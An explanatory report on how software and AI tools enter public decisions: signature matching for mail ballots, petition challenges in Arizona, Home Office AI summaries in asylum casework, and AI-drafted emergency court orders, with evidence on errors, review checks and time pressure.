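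They also found the county mattered more than anything else they measured. After they accounted for age, race, education and income, a ballot in some counties was four to seven times as likely to be rejected as a ballot in others. Counties that rejected fewer ballots seemed more willing to accept an inconclusive signature. So two offices can follow the same state rules, satisfy the same auditors and still treat the same inconclusive signature differently. A common software threshold would make the first pass more uniform, but people would still review the doubtful cases.

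The auditors' agreement is better evidence against obvious mistakes than against clever forgeries. The auditors looked at the same images as the staff, so a good imitation could have fooled both. Only the voter can say for certain who signed, and a county does not contact voters whose signatures it accepts.

In Washington, younger voters, men and members of some racial and ethnic groups were more likely to have their ballots rejected. The auditors found no evidence of bias in the individual decisions and could not explain the differences. In Rowan County, by contrast, the flagged voters were mostly old. The findings are compatible because the Washington ballots were rejected by people, sometimes for having no signature, while the Rowan County voters were flagged because software could not match their signatures. But adding software to a human process may shift mistakes onto a different group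 of voters, and an election office will notice this only if it records the ages of the voters it flags and those it rejects.

### Petition challenges in Arizona

Candidates for state office in Arizona must hand in petitions signed by enough registered voters. No official checks the signatures at first. Any eligible voter can sue to have a candidate removed, but only within ten days after the filing deadline. If nobody sues, the candidate stays on the ballot. Election lawyer Tim La Sota told the Arizona Capitol Times (*Automated petition review*) that an unchallenged candidate could write "Mickey Mouse" 5,000 times and still get on the ballot.

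A challenger has to go through the petitions line by line. Each signer must be registered in the right district, belong to the candidate's party or to none, and give a legible name, address and date. Checking this is slow, and the ten-day limit makes software attractive. In 2024, two lawyers at Snell & Wilmer launched a program called Veracity Petitions to find invalid signatures.

Challengers dropped four lawsuits that relied on the program that year after the candidates' lawyers, working for both parties, found that most of the signatures it had marked as invalid were in fact valid. In one case, 77 of 103 alleged defects were baseless. In another, a county report found that 449 of 820 challenged signatures were valid. Andy Gaona, who defended a congressional candidate in one of the cases, wrote to the firm that its whole case rested on the "abject failure" of the software. The two lawyers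 who launched it did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

The software's errors did not remove these candidates, because in each case the opposing side in court had a strong reason to check every line. Not all candidates can afford such a check. Challengers sued 21 candidates in 2024, and 11 of them withdrew. Some may have had hopeless petitions, and the newspaper does not connect the withdrawals to software. But a candidate with a few days to answer several hundred alleged defects could easily give up before discovering that half of them are wrong.

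The cases also show how software can shift work from the side making a claim to others. A program can produce 820 objections quickly, but the candidate's lawyers or the county have to look up each voter. Kory Langhofer, another election lawyer and co-founder of a competing program called Signafide, says at least two people check its results before it flags a signature. That puts the work back on the side making the claim. Veracity Petitions now also promises validation by lawyers and reviewers on its website, and law firms planned to use such software again for the 2026 elections.

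When a county questions the signature on a mail ballot, the voter is in a weaker position than these candidates. Nobody has to prove in court that the signature is invalid, and the voter usually has no lawyer. The voter has to rely on the notice and the cure period for the protection that the opposing lawyers provided in Arizona.

### The 2026 midterms and federal advice

Counties including Washoe used signature software in the November 2026 midterms, but the main fights over mail ballots were about other things. Nissenbaum (2026) reported in *Election officials played a key role in the Supreme Court battle* that a Supreme Court ruling froze new restrictions on mail ballots before the election. In *USPS whistleblower says rushed new mail ballot systems could disenfranchise voters*, Nissenbaum (2026) reported an anonymous whistleblower's complaint that the Postal Service had rushed its new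 ballot-handling systems and not tested them enough. Votebeat's *After Trump attacks on voting by mail, a growing number of Americans* (2026) found that more people were choosing to vote early in person, partly because they had lost confidence in the mail.

The round-up in electionline's *Daily News* (2026) for the last days of November included certifications, a recount request in an Alaskan race decided by 59 votes, and allegations of fake signatures on a minimum-wage petition in Washington, D.C. It also listed a report that Orange County had received a record number of ballots on and after Election Day. A late rush like this strains signature checking, and Orange County has had no software to help check signatures.

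The lack of a prominent dispute about signature software is only weak evidence that it worked well, because its errors seldom lead to complaints. A voter whose ballot the county wrongly rejected may have missed the notice, and a voter whose envelope someone else signed may never find out.

Federal advice on AI barely covers signature checking. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *AI in Action*, published in March 2026, describes offices that used AI to draft social media posts, schedule poll workers, forecast turnout, transcribe meetings and write training materials. It advises officials to start with small, low-risk tasks rather than legal determinations or "mission-critical processes". It also tells them to review all outputs and never to enter information about individual voters.

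*EVA*, a presentation published by the National Association of Secretaries of State, describes a tool with similar safeguards. EVA answers election officials' questions using only official election materials, has no open access to the internet and makes no decisions. Officials must verify its answers and take difficult questions to a legal authority.

This advice suits chatbots, but using signature software goes against nearly all of it. The software compares individual voters' signatures as part of deciding which votes count, and its main benefit is that staff don't have to review most of the signatures it accepts. If an office followed the Commission's rule about reviewing all outputs, it would have to check every accepted envelope by hand, and the software would save very little time.

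The Commission's suggestion to test an AI on cases with known answers would still be useful here. The office that forecast turnout first had the AI predict figures from past elections, so staff could compare its predictions with figures they already knew. A county could similarly test signature software before an election, using envelopes that volunteers had signed for themselves and for each other. Unlike the North Carolina trial, this would show how many false signatures the software accepts.

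## Deciding asylum claims with AI summaries

An election worker can usually judge a signature in a few minutes, but an asylum caseworker may have to read an interview transcript of 50 pages or more and then research conditions in the country the claimant left. Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion by three barristers, explains that British courts require decision makers to take "everything material into account", so caseworkers can skip little of this work. The Home Office's two AI tools are meant to shorten the reading, so their safety depends on whether caseworkers still read enough to notice the tools' mistakes.

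### Where the tools enter the caseworker's day

A claimant has a short screening interview and later a substantive one, in which they explain in detail what they fear and why. The Home Office usually records the second interview and makes a transcript available to the claimant. A caseworker then decides whether the claimant has a characteristic, such as a religion or a political opinion, that could lead to persecution, and whether they really fear it. If so, the caseworker considers whether persecution is reasonably likely if the claimant goes back.

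The transcript provides most of the evidence about the claimant's story, and caseworkers use the AI summary to learn or recall the case before deciding. They use the search tool to find information about the country, which provides most of the evidence about the risk the claimant would face on return, when they prepare for the interview and again when they write the decision.

A caseworker who conducted the interview may notice that a summary has left something out. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) reports that 73% of the caseworkers who answered a survey in summer 2025 always or often used an "interview-decide" model, in which the same person conducts the interview and decides the claim. But caseworkers were leaving at a rate of 42% a year, typically after about 11 months in the job. The summary is most useful when a colleague takes over a case, but its omissions are also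 hardest to notice then, because the colleague did not conduct the interview.

The search tool reached all asylum caseworkers in July 2025. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) notes that the Home Office had planned to introduce the summaries in January 2026, but Norris told Parliament they became operational on 27 April. Both tools use GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, through Microsoft's cloud service.

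### What the 2024 pilots measured

The Home Office tested each tool in two of its decision-making units. Some caseworkers had the tool and a comparison group did not. Both groups logged information about each case. The pilot of the summaries ran in two phases.

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| **Dates in 2024** | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| **Caseworkers with the tool** | 60, then 45 | 50 |
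| **Caseworkers without it** | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| **Cases logged with the tool** | 334 | 270 |
| **Cases logged without it** | 95 | 214 |
| **Average time saved per case** | 23 minutes (32%) | 37 minutes |

Caseworkers with the search tool saved about 12 of the 37 minutes before the interview and 25 while writing the decision.

Specialists read every summary before the caseworkers did and removed 9% for being inaccurate or missing information. Caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. A survey of people who used the remaining summaries had only 26 respondents. Of these, 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information, and 23% (about six people) were not fully confident in what it contained.

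The summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple. The legal opinion assumes that the search tool does not show its sources either, but the tool's users said that it gave sufficient information and references for 82% of their queries.

The Home Office found no sign that either tool made decisions better or worse. Quality assessors reviewed a small selection of decisions (a "dip sample") and upheld a similar proportion with and without the tool. None of the faults they recorded in the summary pilot involved the summaries.

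This is weak evidence of safety. The evaluation does not give the sample size, but even if the assessors had reviewed all 429 logged cases in the summary pilot, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would have been about 11 percentage points, so a real fall of ten points could have gone unnoticed. The specialists had also removed the worst summaries, so the comparison does not show how caseworkers would have coped with them. An assessor who finds that a caseworker overlooked a threat also can't tell whether the summary caused the mistake without comparing the summary with the transcript.

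The Home Office checked for overreliance by asking users about it. In 11 interviews after the second phase, nobody thought the summary had influenced their decision. But the essay experiment by Zhi and colleagues suggested that people are poor judges of their own thinking. The estimates of time saved also came from participants' own logs, and the Home Office chose units based on availability, so they may not have been typical.

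Norris said that the Cabinet Office's Evaluation Taskforce had reviewed and agreed the methods. These were reasonable for a first trial, and the evaluation recommends a larger trial after deployment. The problem is treating the lack of a measured change as proof that nothing changed.

### What a caseworker can check in 23 minutes

If the 23 minutes saved is 32% of the time caseworkers normally spend on a transcript, they spend about 72 minutes without the summary and 49 with it. The 49 minutes include any checking the pilot users did. If further checking takes 23 minutes or more, the tool saves no time.

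Suppose a summary contains 30 factual statements. If every statement linked to its source, a caseworker might check each in 30 seconds and all 30 in 15 minutes, which would still save eight minutes. If finding each passage by hand took a minute, checking them all would take half an hour, and the caseworker would end up seven minutes slower than without the tool. Some pilot users said they saved little time because the references were missing. Even with links, a caseworker looking for omissions would have to read the transcript, which takes the full 72 minutes.

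Norris told Parliament that caseworkers must read all the evidence before they decide a claim. The legal opinion expresses doubt that they can do this and still save time. Illingworth goes further and argues that summaries save time only to the extent that caseworkers read them instead of the transcript.

That is probably too strong. Someone who already knows the outline of a story can read the same pages faster, and a caseworker who has read the transcript once may use the summary instead of rereading it. But the published evaluation does not show which pages people opened, so it does not show how much of the 23 minutes came from reading faster and how much from skipping pages.

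The legal opinion suggests a tool that would make an index instead of a summary, for example by listing the paragraphs in which a claimant describes torture. An index can also miss a paragraph, but the caseworker using it would read the claimant's own words and might notice a missed paragraph nearby. An index would probably save less time than a summary.

Whether caseworkers have time to check also depends on how managers use the time the tools save, which is an hour per case if caseworkers get the full benefit of both. The Home Office raised its productivity targets in July 2025, by which time the search tool had reached every unit. Tuckett does not connect the two events, but if meeting higher targets takes up the whole hour, caseworkers can't use it for checking.

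### Failures after the rollout

Home Office specialists have checked 203 of the summaries produced since the rollout. Illingworth, who read the department's replies to freedom of information requests, reports that 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed, which leaves 19 unaccounted for. Specialists recheck any summary that fails or that someone flags. They rechecked 56, and 30 failed the second check.

EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that Open Rights Group therefore gives two rates, 22% after the first review and 15% (30 of 203) after the second. If the specialists chose the summaries at random, the margin of error puts the lower rate between about 10% and 20%, so even that rate is probably worse than the 9% in the pilot.

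The two standards differ, though. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries that were inaccurate or missing information. In live use, a summary fails if specialists find it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it a score of 2 or below for factual consistency. They also score its relevance, which includes whether it left out the most important facts, but a poor relevance score can't make it fail. An accurate, readable summary that omits a death threat could therefore pass, unless the specialist decided that the omission made it useless for understanding the case. The new test may be more lenient than the old one on omissions, the error that caseworkers are least able to notice.

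The figures also don't show what kinds of mistakes the specialists found. The legal opinion lists several that researchers have observed in language models. A model can invent a fact, overlook material in the middle of a long text, misread an ambiguous phrase or miss something the speaker only implied. Models may also do worse with cultures that appear less often in English-language writing. All of these could matter in an interview where someone describes abuse through an interpreter.

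Open Rights Group says that specialists checked just 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. This is consistent with 203 checked summaries out of 70,000, but 70,000 is the group's estimate of the number of cases, based on the Home Office's monthly average of 17,515 multiplied by four. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced.

The true number is probably much lower. The tool came into use at the end of April, so it covered about three of the four months. The total number of cases waiting for a first decision had also fallen below 50,000 the previous November. If the tool produced 20,000 summaries, the specialists checked 1% of them.

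Checking 203 summaries gives a rough estimate of the error rate, whichever total is right, but it does almost nothing to protect individual claimants. In the pilot, specialists stopped bad summaries before caseworkers saw them, whereas nearly all live summaries now go to caseworkers without that check. At a failure rate of 15%, 3,000 summaries in a batch of 20,000 would be unfit for use. Caseworkers can report bad summaries to a feedback inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Some caseworkers probably corrected mistakes without reporting them, so the number of reports can't be used to measure how often the tool fails.

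There is even less information about the search tool. In April, Norris said that specialists were still testing it. His successor, Anna Turley, confirmed in a letter described by EIN that the testing had stopped by August. The Home Office may soon have to test both tools again. OpenAI plans to retire GPT-4 in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). If that includes the version these tools use, the error rates measured so far won't apply to its replacement.

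The national figures don't show the expected gain in speed either. Open Rights Group calculated that caseworkers made about 42% fewer initial decisions a month from April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and the average wait between interview and decision grew by 29%. The tools didn't necessarily cause this. The number of people waiting for a decision halved in the year to June, so there were fewer cases to decide, and those left may have been harder.

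### The Home Office's reply and the legal opinion

In response to critics, a Home Office spokesperson told WIRED that trained caseworkers make the decisions and use AI only to help them navigate interview records and policy information, according to Bot Mutiny. The department says the tools "cannot be used in isolation" and has promised to publish updated evaluations.

The legal opinion accepts that the tools cannot lawfully decide a claim, but warns that caseworkers with too little time will rely on the AI's text instead of the transcript, whether or not anyone intended this. The Home Office's quality checks cover whether a caseworker considered all the documents submitted with a claim but, according to Illingworth, not the summary. Open Rights Group says that caseworkers have no duty to verify AI output against the source. A caseworker could therefore follow the rules and still write a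 refusal from a summary that contradicts the transcript they read days earlier.

The barristers conclude that a court could find a decision unlawful if the caseworker relied on a summary that left out relevant evidence, because the caseworker never considered that evidence. A decision could also fail if it was based on a fact that the summary got wrong. They add that the Home Office has a heightened duty to investigate how accurate the tools are and how they affect decisions.

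The opinion's firmest conclusion is that claimants have a right to know that AI is involved and to see what it wrote about them, and that keeping this from them is probably unlawful. Turley confirmed in August that claimants "are not specifically told". A campaign group commissioned the opinion, which relies only on public information about the tools, so it is best read as the case that a claimant's lawyers would make. The argument about openness depends least on the missing information, because the Home Office admits that it does not specifically tell claimants about the AI.

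The independent inspector of borders and immigration may look into the tools. According to Bot Mutiny, the inspectorate asked Open Rights Group for more information in autumn 2026 while choosing its topics for the next year, but would not confirm those topics. The UK's data regulator is investigating the Home Office's refusal to tell the group how staff use the tools and how they learned to use them.

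The inspectorate's last report on asylum casework covered AI only briefly, and the inspection took place before the summaries reached all caseworkers. Tuckett, the chief inspector, found that the search tool varied in effectiveness and reliability. Inspectors also found that staff had misused general-purpose chatbots, including ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, in interviews and decision letters. Managers said they had dealt with this misuse. Of the 252 caseworkers who answered the survey question about AI, 38 had used a tool other than the two approved ones.

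### Targets, short interviews and missing evidence about deadlines

None of this evidence measures what happens to AI-assisted asylum decisions as a deadline approaches. The pilots compared people with and without a tool, and the published results of the live checks combine several months. A direct test would follow the same caseworkers through ordinary weeks and the last weeks before a target date, record how much of each transcript they read, and have specialists look for missed facts in both periods.

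The inspection shows that caseworkers were short of time. The Home Office aimed to cut the queue for first decisions to below 50,000 by September 2025, then moved the deadline to December and met the target in November. In the inspectorate's survey, 84% of caseworkers said senior managers put quantity first, and only about a quarter said they regularly met their own targets.

Interviews were short too. More than three-quarters of caseworkers disagreed that two hours was long enough to explore a claim thoroughly. The Home Office says it has allowed up to three hours where necessary since November 2024. But inspectors who read case files found that caseworkers had asked claimants to limit their answers and had failed to explore important facts. Between October 2024 and June 2025, about 18% of completed interviews had to be followed by another, compared with 2% in an earlier period when interviews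 had no time limit.

The inspectors calculated that 54% of sampled decisions in the year to October 2025 were satisfactory, while the Home Office calculated 62%. Both figures are well below the 75% target, which the department had met or narrowly missed in 2019 and 2020. AIDA's *Regular procedure*, part of a database on European asylum systems, cites a similar result from the National Audit Office, which found significant or more serious errors in 42% of sampled decisions.

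Time pressure is a plausible cause of this decline but not the only one. In 2023 the Home Office quickly recruited more than 800 caseworkers without testing them for the skills the job requires, and it shortened their training. Inspectors can't separate the effects of these changes from those of the targets.

These problems affect AI summaries even if the software works perfectly. A summary can contain only what the interview brought out, and it may read smoothly even if the caseworker cut the claimant off before the most important part. The pilots are also less reassuring because the starting point is poor. If nearly half of decisions are unsatisfactory without AI, a similar rate with AI shows only that the tool made no visible difference.

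### How a summary error can last until removal

Suppose a claimant says on page 31 of a 50-page transcript that a police officer who knew his name threatened to kill him. The summary mentions his political activity but leaves out the threat. He receives the transcript but never sees the summary, and he finds nothing to correct because page 31 is accurate.

The caseworker did not conduct the interview and has several other decisions to finish that week. Working mainly from the summary, she refuses the claim because the claimant has not shown that the authorities know who he is. Her letter gives this as her own reasoning and does not mention AI. The quality assessors sample only a small share of decisions and don't pick this one.

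On appeal, he or his lawyer can show the judge page 31, but neither will know that the mistake began with a summary. The judge will see a caseworker's ordinary oversight, and the Home Office will have no reason to look for the same omission in other cases. If the Home Office has certified his claim as clearly unfounded, he has no appeal, and the mistake may still be uncorrected when the Home Office removes him.

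The simplest safeguard would be to show the claimant the summary before the caseworker decides. He knows what he said and what matters most in his story, so he could probably find the omission faster than any specialist. This would add some days to each case, and many claimants would need a translation and advice. That burden seems modest when an error may send someone back to persecution, and the failure rate in live use suggests that the corrections would be worth having.

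A refusal that came before a British judge in July 2026 contained a different kind of error. The Home Office had rejected the claim of a Moroccan woman who fled with her child from a husband she said would kill her. It cited a country policy note dated July 2021 as evidence that Morocco could protect her. The Law Platform's *UK judge questions Home Office's alleged AI use after fake evidence cited* reports that the judge found the note did not exist and suspected that AI had invented it. It is not known whether either of the two asylum tools was involved.

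No one who handled the refusal at the Home Office caught the false note, although a search of the department's own published notes would have exposed it. The judge could look for the document because the refusal letter named it, but a letter based on an incomplete summary contains no similar clue that something is wrong.

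## Drafting emergency court orders with AI

A judge's order can cite things that do not exist, as the Home Office's refusal letter did, and an emergency order binds people before any higher court has reviewed it. In July 2025, a federal court in Mississippi blocked a state law with an order that a law clerk had used AI to draft. The order named the wrong parties and cited evidence nobody could find.

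### From motion to order

An emergency order begins with a motion, in which the applicant's lawyers ask for the order and explain the harm they fear. The evidence is usually thin, and much of it is declarations, signed statements that the other side has had little chance to challenge. A law clerk, who researches and writes for the judge, reads the papers and drafts an order. The judge reviews and signs it, and the court enters it on the docket, the official record of the case. The order usually takes effect at once.

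All of this may have to happen in days or hours. In July 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI asked a federal court to block a Minnesota law against apps that make fake nude images, three days before the law took effect. Techdirt reports that the judge refused, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue. A judge can refuse to rush for an applicant who created the urgency, but someone who learns on Monday that the government will deport them on Tuesday could not have sued earlier.

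AI can enter at most stages of this work, and a court in a hurry can skip a check at every one:

| Stage | Where AI can enter | Check that a hurried court can lose |
|---|---|---|
| **Motion** | The applicant's lawyer uses it to find cases and write the argument | The lawyer looks up every case |
| **Record** | The clerk uses it to summarise the declarations | The clerk reads the declarations |
| **Draft** | The clerk uses it to write the background or the reasoning | A second clerk compares the draft with the papers |
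| **Judge's review** | The judge uses it to prepare questions | The judge reads both sides' papers as well as the draft |
| **Docketing** | Rarely | Someone confirms that this is the version the judge approved |
| **Effect** | Rarely | The other side answers before the order binds it |

### The Mississippi restraining order

The Mississippi law restricts diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and universities. Teachers, students and parents sued in June 2025, and on 20 July Judge Henry Wingate issued a temporary restraining order against it. Three months later, Wingate (2025) told the head of the federal courts' administrative office in a letter that a clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool that writes answers from the sources it finds, to prepare the order. The clerk had used it as a "foundational drafting assistant" to pull together public information from the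 docket.

Wingate's staff normally put every draft through several levels of review, including software that checks citations. This time, an early draft went onto the docket without that review. Wingate called this "a lapse in human oversight", but he didn't say in his letter who posted the draft or whether he had read it himself.

*Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026) lists the errors an appeal court later found in the order. The order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, including the Mississippi Library Association, and two defendants nobody had sued. It quoted four phrases, such as "critical race theory", that do not appear in the law. It stated without evidence that three universities had already cancelled programmes because of the law. It also relied on declarations from four people who appear nowhere in the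 record and may not exist.

The state's lawyers asked Wingate to correct the order on 22 July, and he replaced it the next day. The new version kept the old date, still blocked the law, and still cited a 1974 case, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*. Vance and Bose (2025) could not find the case and published their doubts in *AI ruling?* within a week of the correction. The appeal court later confirmed that the case did not exist. Whoever corrected the order had apparently fixed what the state complained about without checking the rest.

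Wingate removed the original order from public view. His letter says he did so to stop people from relying on it, and that the docket recorded the replacement. Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* that the appeal court found he had replaced the order without explanation. When the state asked him to restore the original and explain the errors, he refused, calling them clerical. "No further explanation is warranted," he wrote on 1 August (ABA Journal, *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations*). He explained the errors in October, after Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, had written to him.

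Later in August 2025, Wingate issued a preliminary injunction blocking parts of the law while the case continued. On 22 October 2026, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeal court that covers Mississippi, vacated the injunction and ordered the case moved to another judge. The majority cited the fabrications and what it saw as misreadings of Supreme Court precedent. It did not decide whether the law is constitutional, and it imposed no sanction. ABC News' *Mississippi DEI ban can go into full effect after Fifth Circuit reversal* (2026) reported that the law would take effect only after the time for requesting a rehearing had passed.

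### Missed review or haste

Wingate mentions his "very busy docket" but does not blame it for the mistake. There are some signs of haste. The order went onto the docket on a Sunday, and the corrected version, which still cited the nonexistent case, followed within a day of the state's motion. But the record does not explain why his staff missed the review. Someone checking the order against the lawsuit, the law and the docket could probably have found most of the errors within an hour, and even an emergency motion often allows that much time.

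Another judge's staff made almost the same mistake when there was no emergency. Investors had sued the drug company CorMedix for allegedly misleading them, and on 30 June 2025 Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey refused the company's request to dismiss the case. Neals (2025) later wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for the research without permission, and that an early draft had gone onto the docket before the usual review.

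The company's lawyers reported the errors on 22 July. According to Grassley's (2025) summary of their complaint, the opinion attributed statements to the defendants that they said they had never made, quoted passages that were not in the cited cases and misstated the outcomes of some of those cases. Neals withdrew the opinion. In late August he issued a corrected version that again refused to dismiss the case, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*.

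So a court can skip its review even when it faces no emergency deadline. A deadline may still make this more likely, but two cases aren't enough to tell. Researchers would need to know how many emergency and ordinary rulings courts draft with AI, and how many of each they issue without review. Another possible explanation, unrelated to time, is that an AI's first draft may be easier to post by mistake because it can look finished, while a person's early draft usually has gaps and notes in it.

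The deadline matters more after a mistake has been made. Neals's opinion stood for 22 days and did little lasting harm, because it only allowed a lawsuit to continue. If the errors in the Mississippi restraining order had taken 22 days to find, the order's initial 14-day limit would already have passed.

Both judges reached the same result after correcting their rulings, but this is weak evidence that the AI's inventions made no difference, because a judge who has already announced a decision has a reason to stand by it. During the Mississippi appeal, one judge asked whether the court could be confident that the inventions had not affected the outcome, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*. Rob McDuff, the plaintiffs' lawyer, acknowledged that the errors were serious but said, perhaps rightly, that AI had not told Wingate to grant the order (Vance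 and Bose, 2026, *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban*).

### Whether the new safeguards fit into a few hours

Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft independently before he sees it. His staff also print each cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach the copies to the final draft. Neals had already banned AI from research and drafting, but only verbally, so he put the ban in writing. He also says he strengthened his review process.

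Neither judge says how long these steps take. Suppose an emergency order cites 20 cases and refers to the evidence 20 times. Finding and printing a case might take two minutes, reading the relevant passage six, and checking a reference to the evidence three. The totals would be roughly these:

| Safeguard | Errors it could expose | Time before the order goes out |
|---|---|---|
| **Printing the cited cases** | Cases that do not exist | 40 minutes |
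| **Second clerk's review** | Misquoted cases and false statements about the evidence | 3 hours |
| **Written ban on AI** | None, if someone breaks it | None |

Even on a very tight schedule, a court could print the cases a draft cites. This would have exposed the nonexistent case in Wingate's corrected order, but not the 11 extra plaintiffs. A second clerk could have found those, but the check takes most of an afternoon and the clerk has to be available, possibly on a Sunday. Three hours isn't enough for the clerk to find out whether the draft ignores the other side's best argument, because that requires reading that side's papers too.

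The written ban takes no time, which makes it attractive near a deadline. But Neals's intern had already broken both his verbal rule and the law school's policy. Writing the rule down removes the excuse of not knowing it, but doesn't help anyone notice when a clerk ignores it. Neals also excludes ordinary research tools from the ban because many, including his own citation checker, now have built-in AI that users cannot avoid.

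More layers of review won't help if a draft can still bypass all of them, and both judges already had several. The printed cases could help prevent this if the person who posts orders refused any order that came without them. A signed note identifying the approved version would serve the same purpose and take about a minute.

### The other side's lawyers

In both cases, the lawyers found errors the court had missed. In Mississippi, both sides noticed them, and the state consulted the plaintiffs before filing its motion, according to Tallahatchie News' *Motion filed to correct errant federal order blocking Mississippi's anti-DEI law*. The lawyers already knew the parties and the evidence they had filed. The losing side also has a strong reason to read every line. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* advises litigants to check any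 ruling against them for made-up material, since this is cheaper than an appeal.

A second clerk may be just as careful, but works for the same judge and may trust the same colleague, while the opposing lawyers have no such loyalty. In Mississippi, they also helped to preserve the evidence, because the state had attached a copy of the original order to a later motion. The appeal court called itself "lucky" to have that copy, as Arrington reports.

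Lawyers are in an awkward position when they suspect a judge of using AI, because that judge will probably decide the rest of their case. The letter from CorMedix's lawyer listed the errors in Neals's opinion without mentioning AI. In *Did federal judge use AI to write order?* (Vance and Bose, 2025), the law professor Christina Frohock says that lawyers can't demand an explanation from a judge the way a judge can from them. Ben Cooper, another law professor, says in the same article that judges often don't face the same kind of accountability as lawyers and that the process is slower.

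Opposing lawyers can make these mistakes too. In June 2026, a different federal judge in Mississippi disqualified the lawyers on both sides of a dispute over legal fees because both had filed briefs with AI-generated errors, according to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors*. If both sides rely on AI without checking its output, an error in the judge's draft may look familiar to everyone and go unnoticed.

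When a judge issues a restraining order without notice to the other side, nobody with an interest in finding mistakes reads the motion or the draft order first. The applicant's lawyer may have used AI to write the motion, and the clerk may use it again to summarise that motion and draft the order. American lawyers generally must disclose facts that hurt their case when the other side is absent, but a lawyer who has not checked an AI-written motion may not know which of its claims are false. The restrained party can object afterwards, but by then it may already have cancelled an event or stopped a sale.

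Even when the other side has notice, it usually sees the order only when the court issues it. In Mississippi, the lawyers needed two days to respond, even though they already knew the case. If a judge refuses to stop a deportation scheduled for that evening, the claimant's lawyer may find a false citation in the refusal the same night and still be too late to prevent the deportation.

### What the courts advise and how many judges use AI

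On 31 July 2025, eleven days after Wingate's order, the federal judiciary sent interim guidance on AI to its judges and staff. According to the summary that the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) gave Grassley, the guidance warns against giving AI core judicial functions such as deciding cases, and urges extreme caution with new legal questions. Under the guidance, users remain accountable for the work, should independently verify everything the AI produces, and should consider whether to disclose that they used it.

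The advice to verify everything is sound, but it is hardest to follow on an emergency motion. These motions also often raise new legal questions, because applicants want to stop laws that no court has yet interpreted. The Administrative Office describes the guidance as general suggestions in its summary, which mentions no separate procedure for urgent work. New York's state courts, by contrast, issued an interim policy that October with rules and restrictions for judges and staff, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Court System Issues Rules for AI Use by Judges, Staff* (2025).

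Formal federal rules on AI may not come soon. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are close to shelving the rulemaking effort. The rule the judiciary published for comment in August 2025 concerned machine-generated evidence at trial, so it would not govern how judges draft orders.

Suppliers also advise users to check AI output. FedScoop's *Use of Perplexity, ChatGPT behind error-ridden orders, federal judges say* reports that a Perplexity spokesperson said the tool was 1.84% inaccurate that day and that users should check its work. The company did not say what the percentage measured. If 1.84% of statements were wrong and errors occurred independently, an order with 100 statements would have an 84% chance of containing at least one error.

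*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 502 randomly chosen federal judges, of whom 112 replied. More than 60% of those who replied had used AI in their judicial work (LawNext, *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work*, 2026), but only 22.4% used it weekly or daily. About a third permitted or encouraged their staff to use it, while 20% prohibited it and nearly 18% discouraged it (Law360, *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*).

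With 112 replies, the margin of error on the 60% is about nine percentage points. The low response rate is a bigger problem, because judges interested in AI may have been more likely to answer. The most common use was legal research, according to Bloomberg Law's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds*. These figures cover judicial work in general, so they don't show how many emergency orders AI helps to write.

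No one knows how many of those orders contain AI errors, either. The Fifth Circuit's prominent 2026 ruling on the problem concerned an order from 2025. A database kept by the French lawyer Damien Charlotin listed 808 American cases involving AI fabrications by March 2026, according to the D.C. Bar's *Guardrails First*. But the Administrative Office does not systematically track even the cases in which judges act on suspected AI errors in lawyers' filings. An invented case in a one-page refusal could easily escape notice if the applicant has no lawyer.

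### Reading more of the record

A judge who bans AI must still rule by the deadline, and may have read only part of the record by then. Suppose a judge and one clerk receive 900 pages at noon and must rule by six. They have 12 working hours between them and set aside four for discussion and writing. If they split the reading and each reads a page a minute, they can read 480 pages in the remaining eight hours, just over half the record.

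Now suppose 100 of the 900 pages matter to the decision, and an AI produces an index that correctly lists 90 of them. The judge and clerk read those 90 first and have time for 390 of the other 810 pages. If they choose those at random, they will find about five of the ten pages the index missed and read about 95 of the 100 pages that matter. If they had no index and chose all 480 pages at random, they would read about 53 of the pages that matter.

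The real benefit would be smaller, because lawyers already direct judges to important pages and some of the AI's references would be useless. But lawyers choose pages that help their own side, and when the other side hasn't been notified of the case, only one side's lawyers choose. The benefit also depends on the judge and clerk reading the pages themselves, not an AI summary.

Albright argues in *Judges On AI* that using AI to organise material for hearings and opinions could leave judges more time for contested issues. Other judges use it to write procedural histories or prepare questions, and one, Anthony Porcelli, used it during a hearing to research a point that had just come up, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026). Supporters of AI consider bans like Neals's an overreaction, Bloomberg Law's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark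 Debate on Technology Use in Courts* reports.

An AI can make mistakes even in a procedural history, which only describes who sued whom and what they filed. Wingate's clerk used Perplexity for much the same purpose, and the resulting order got the parties and the evidence wrong. As with the asylum interviews, an index would have been safer. The clerk could have asked the AI where to find the list of parties instead of having it write one.

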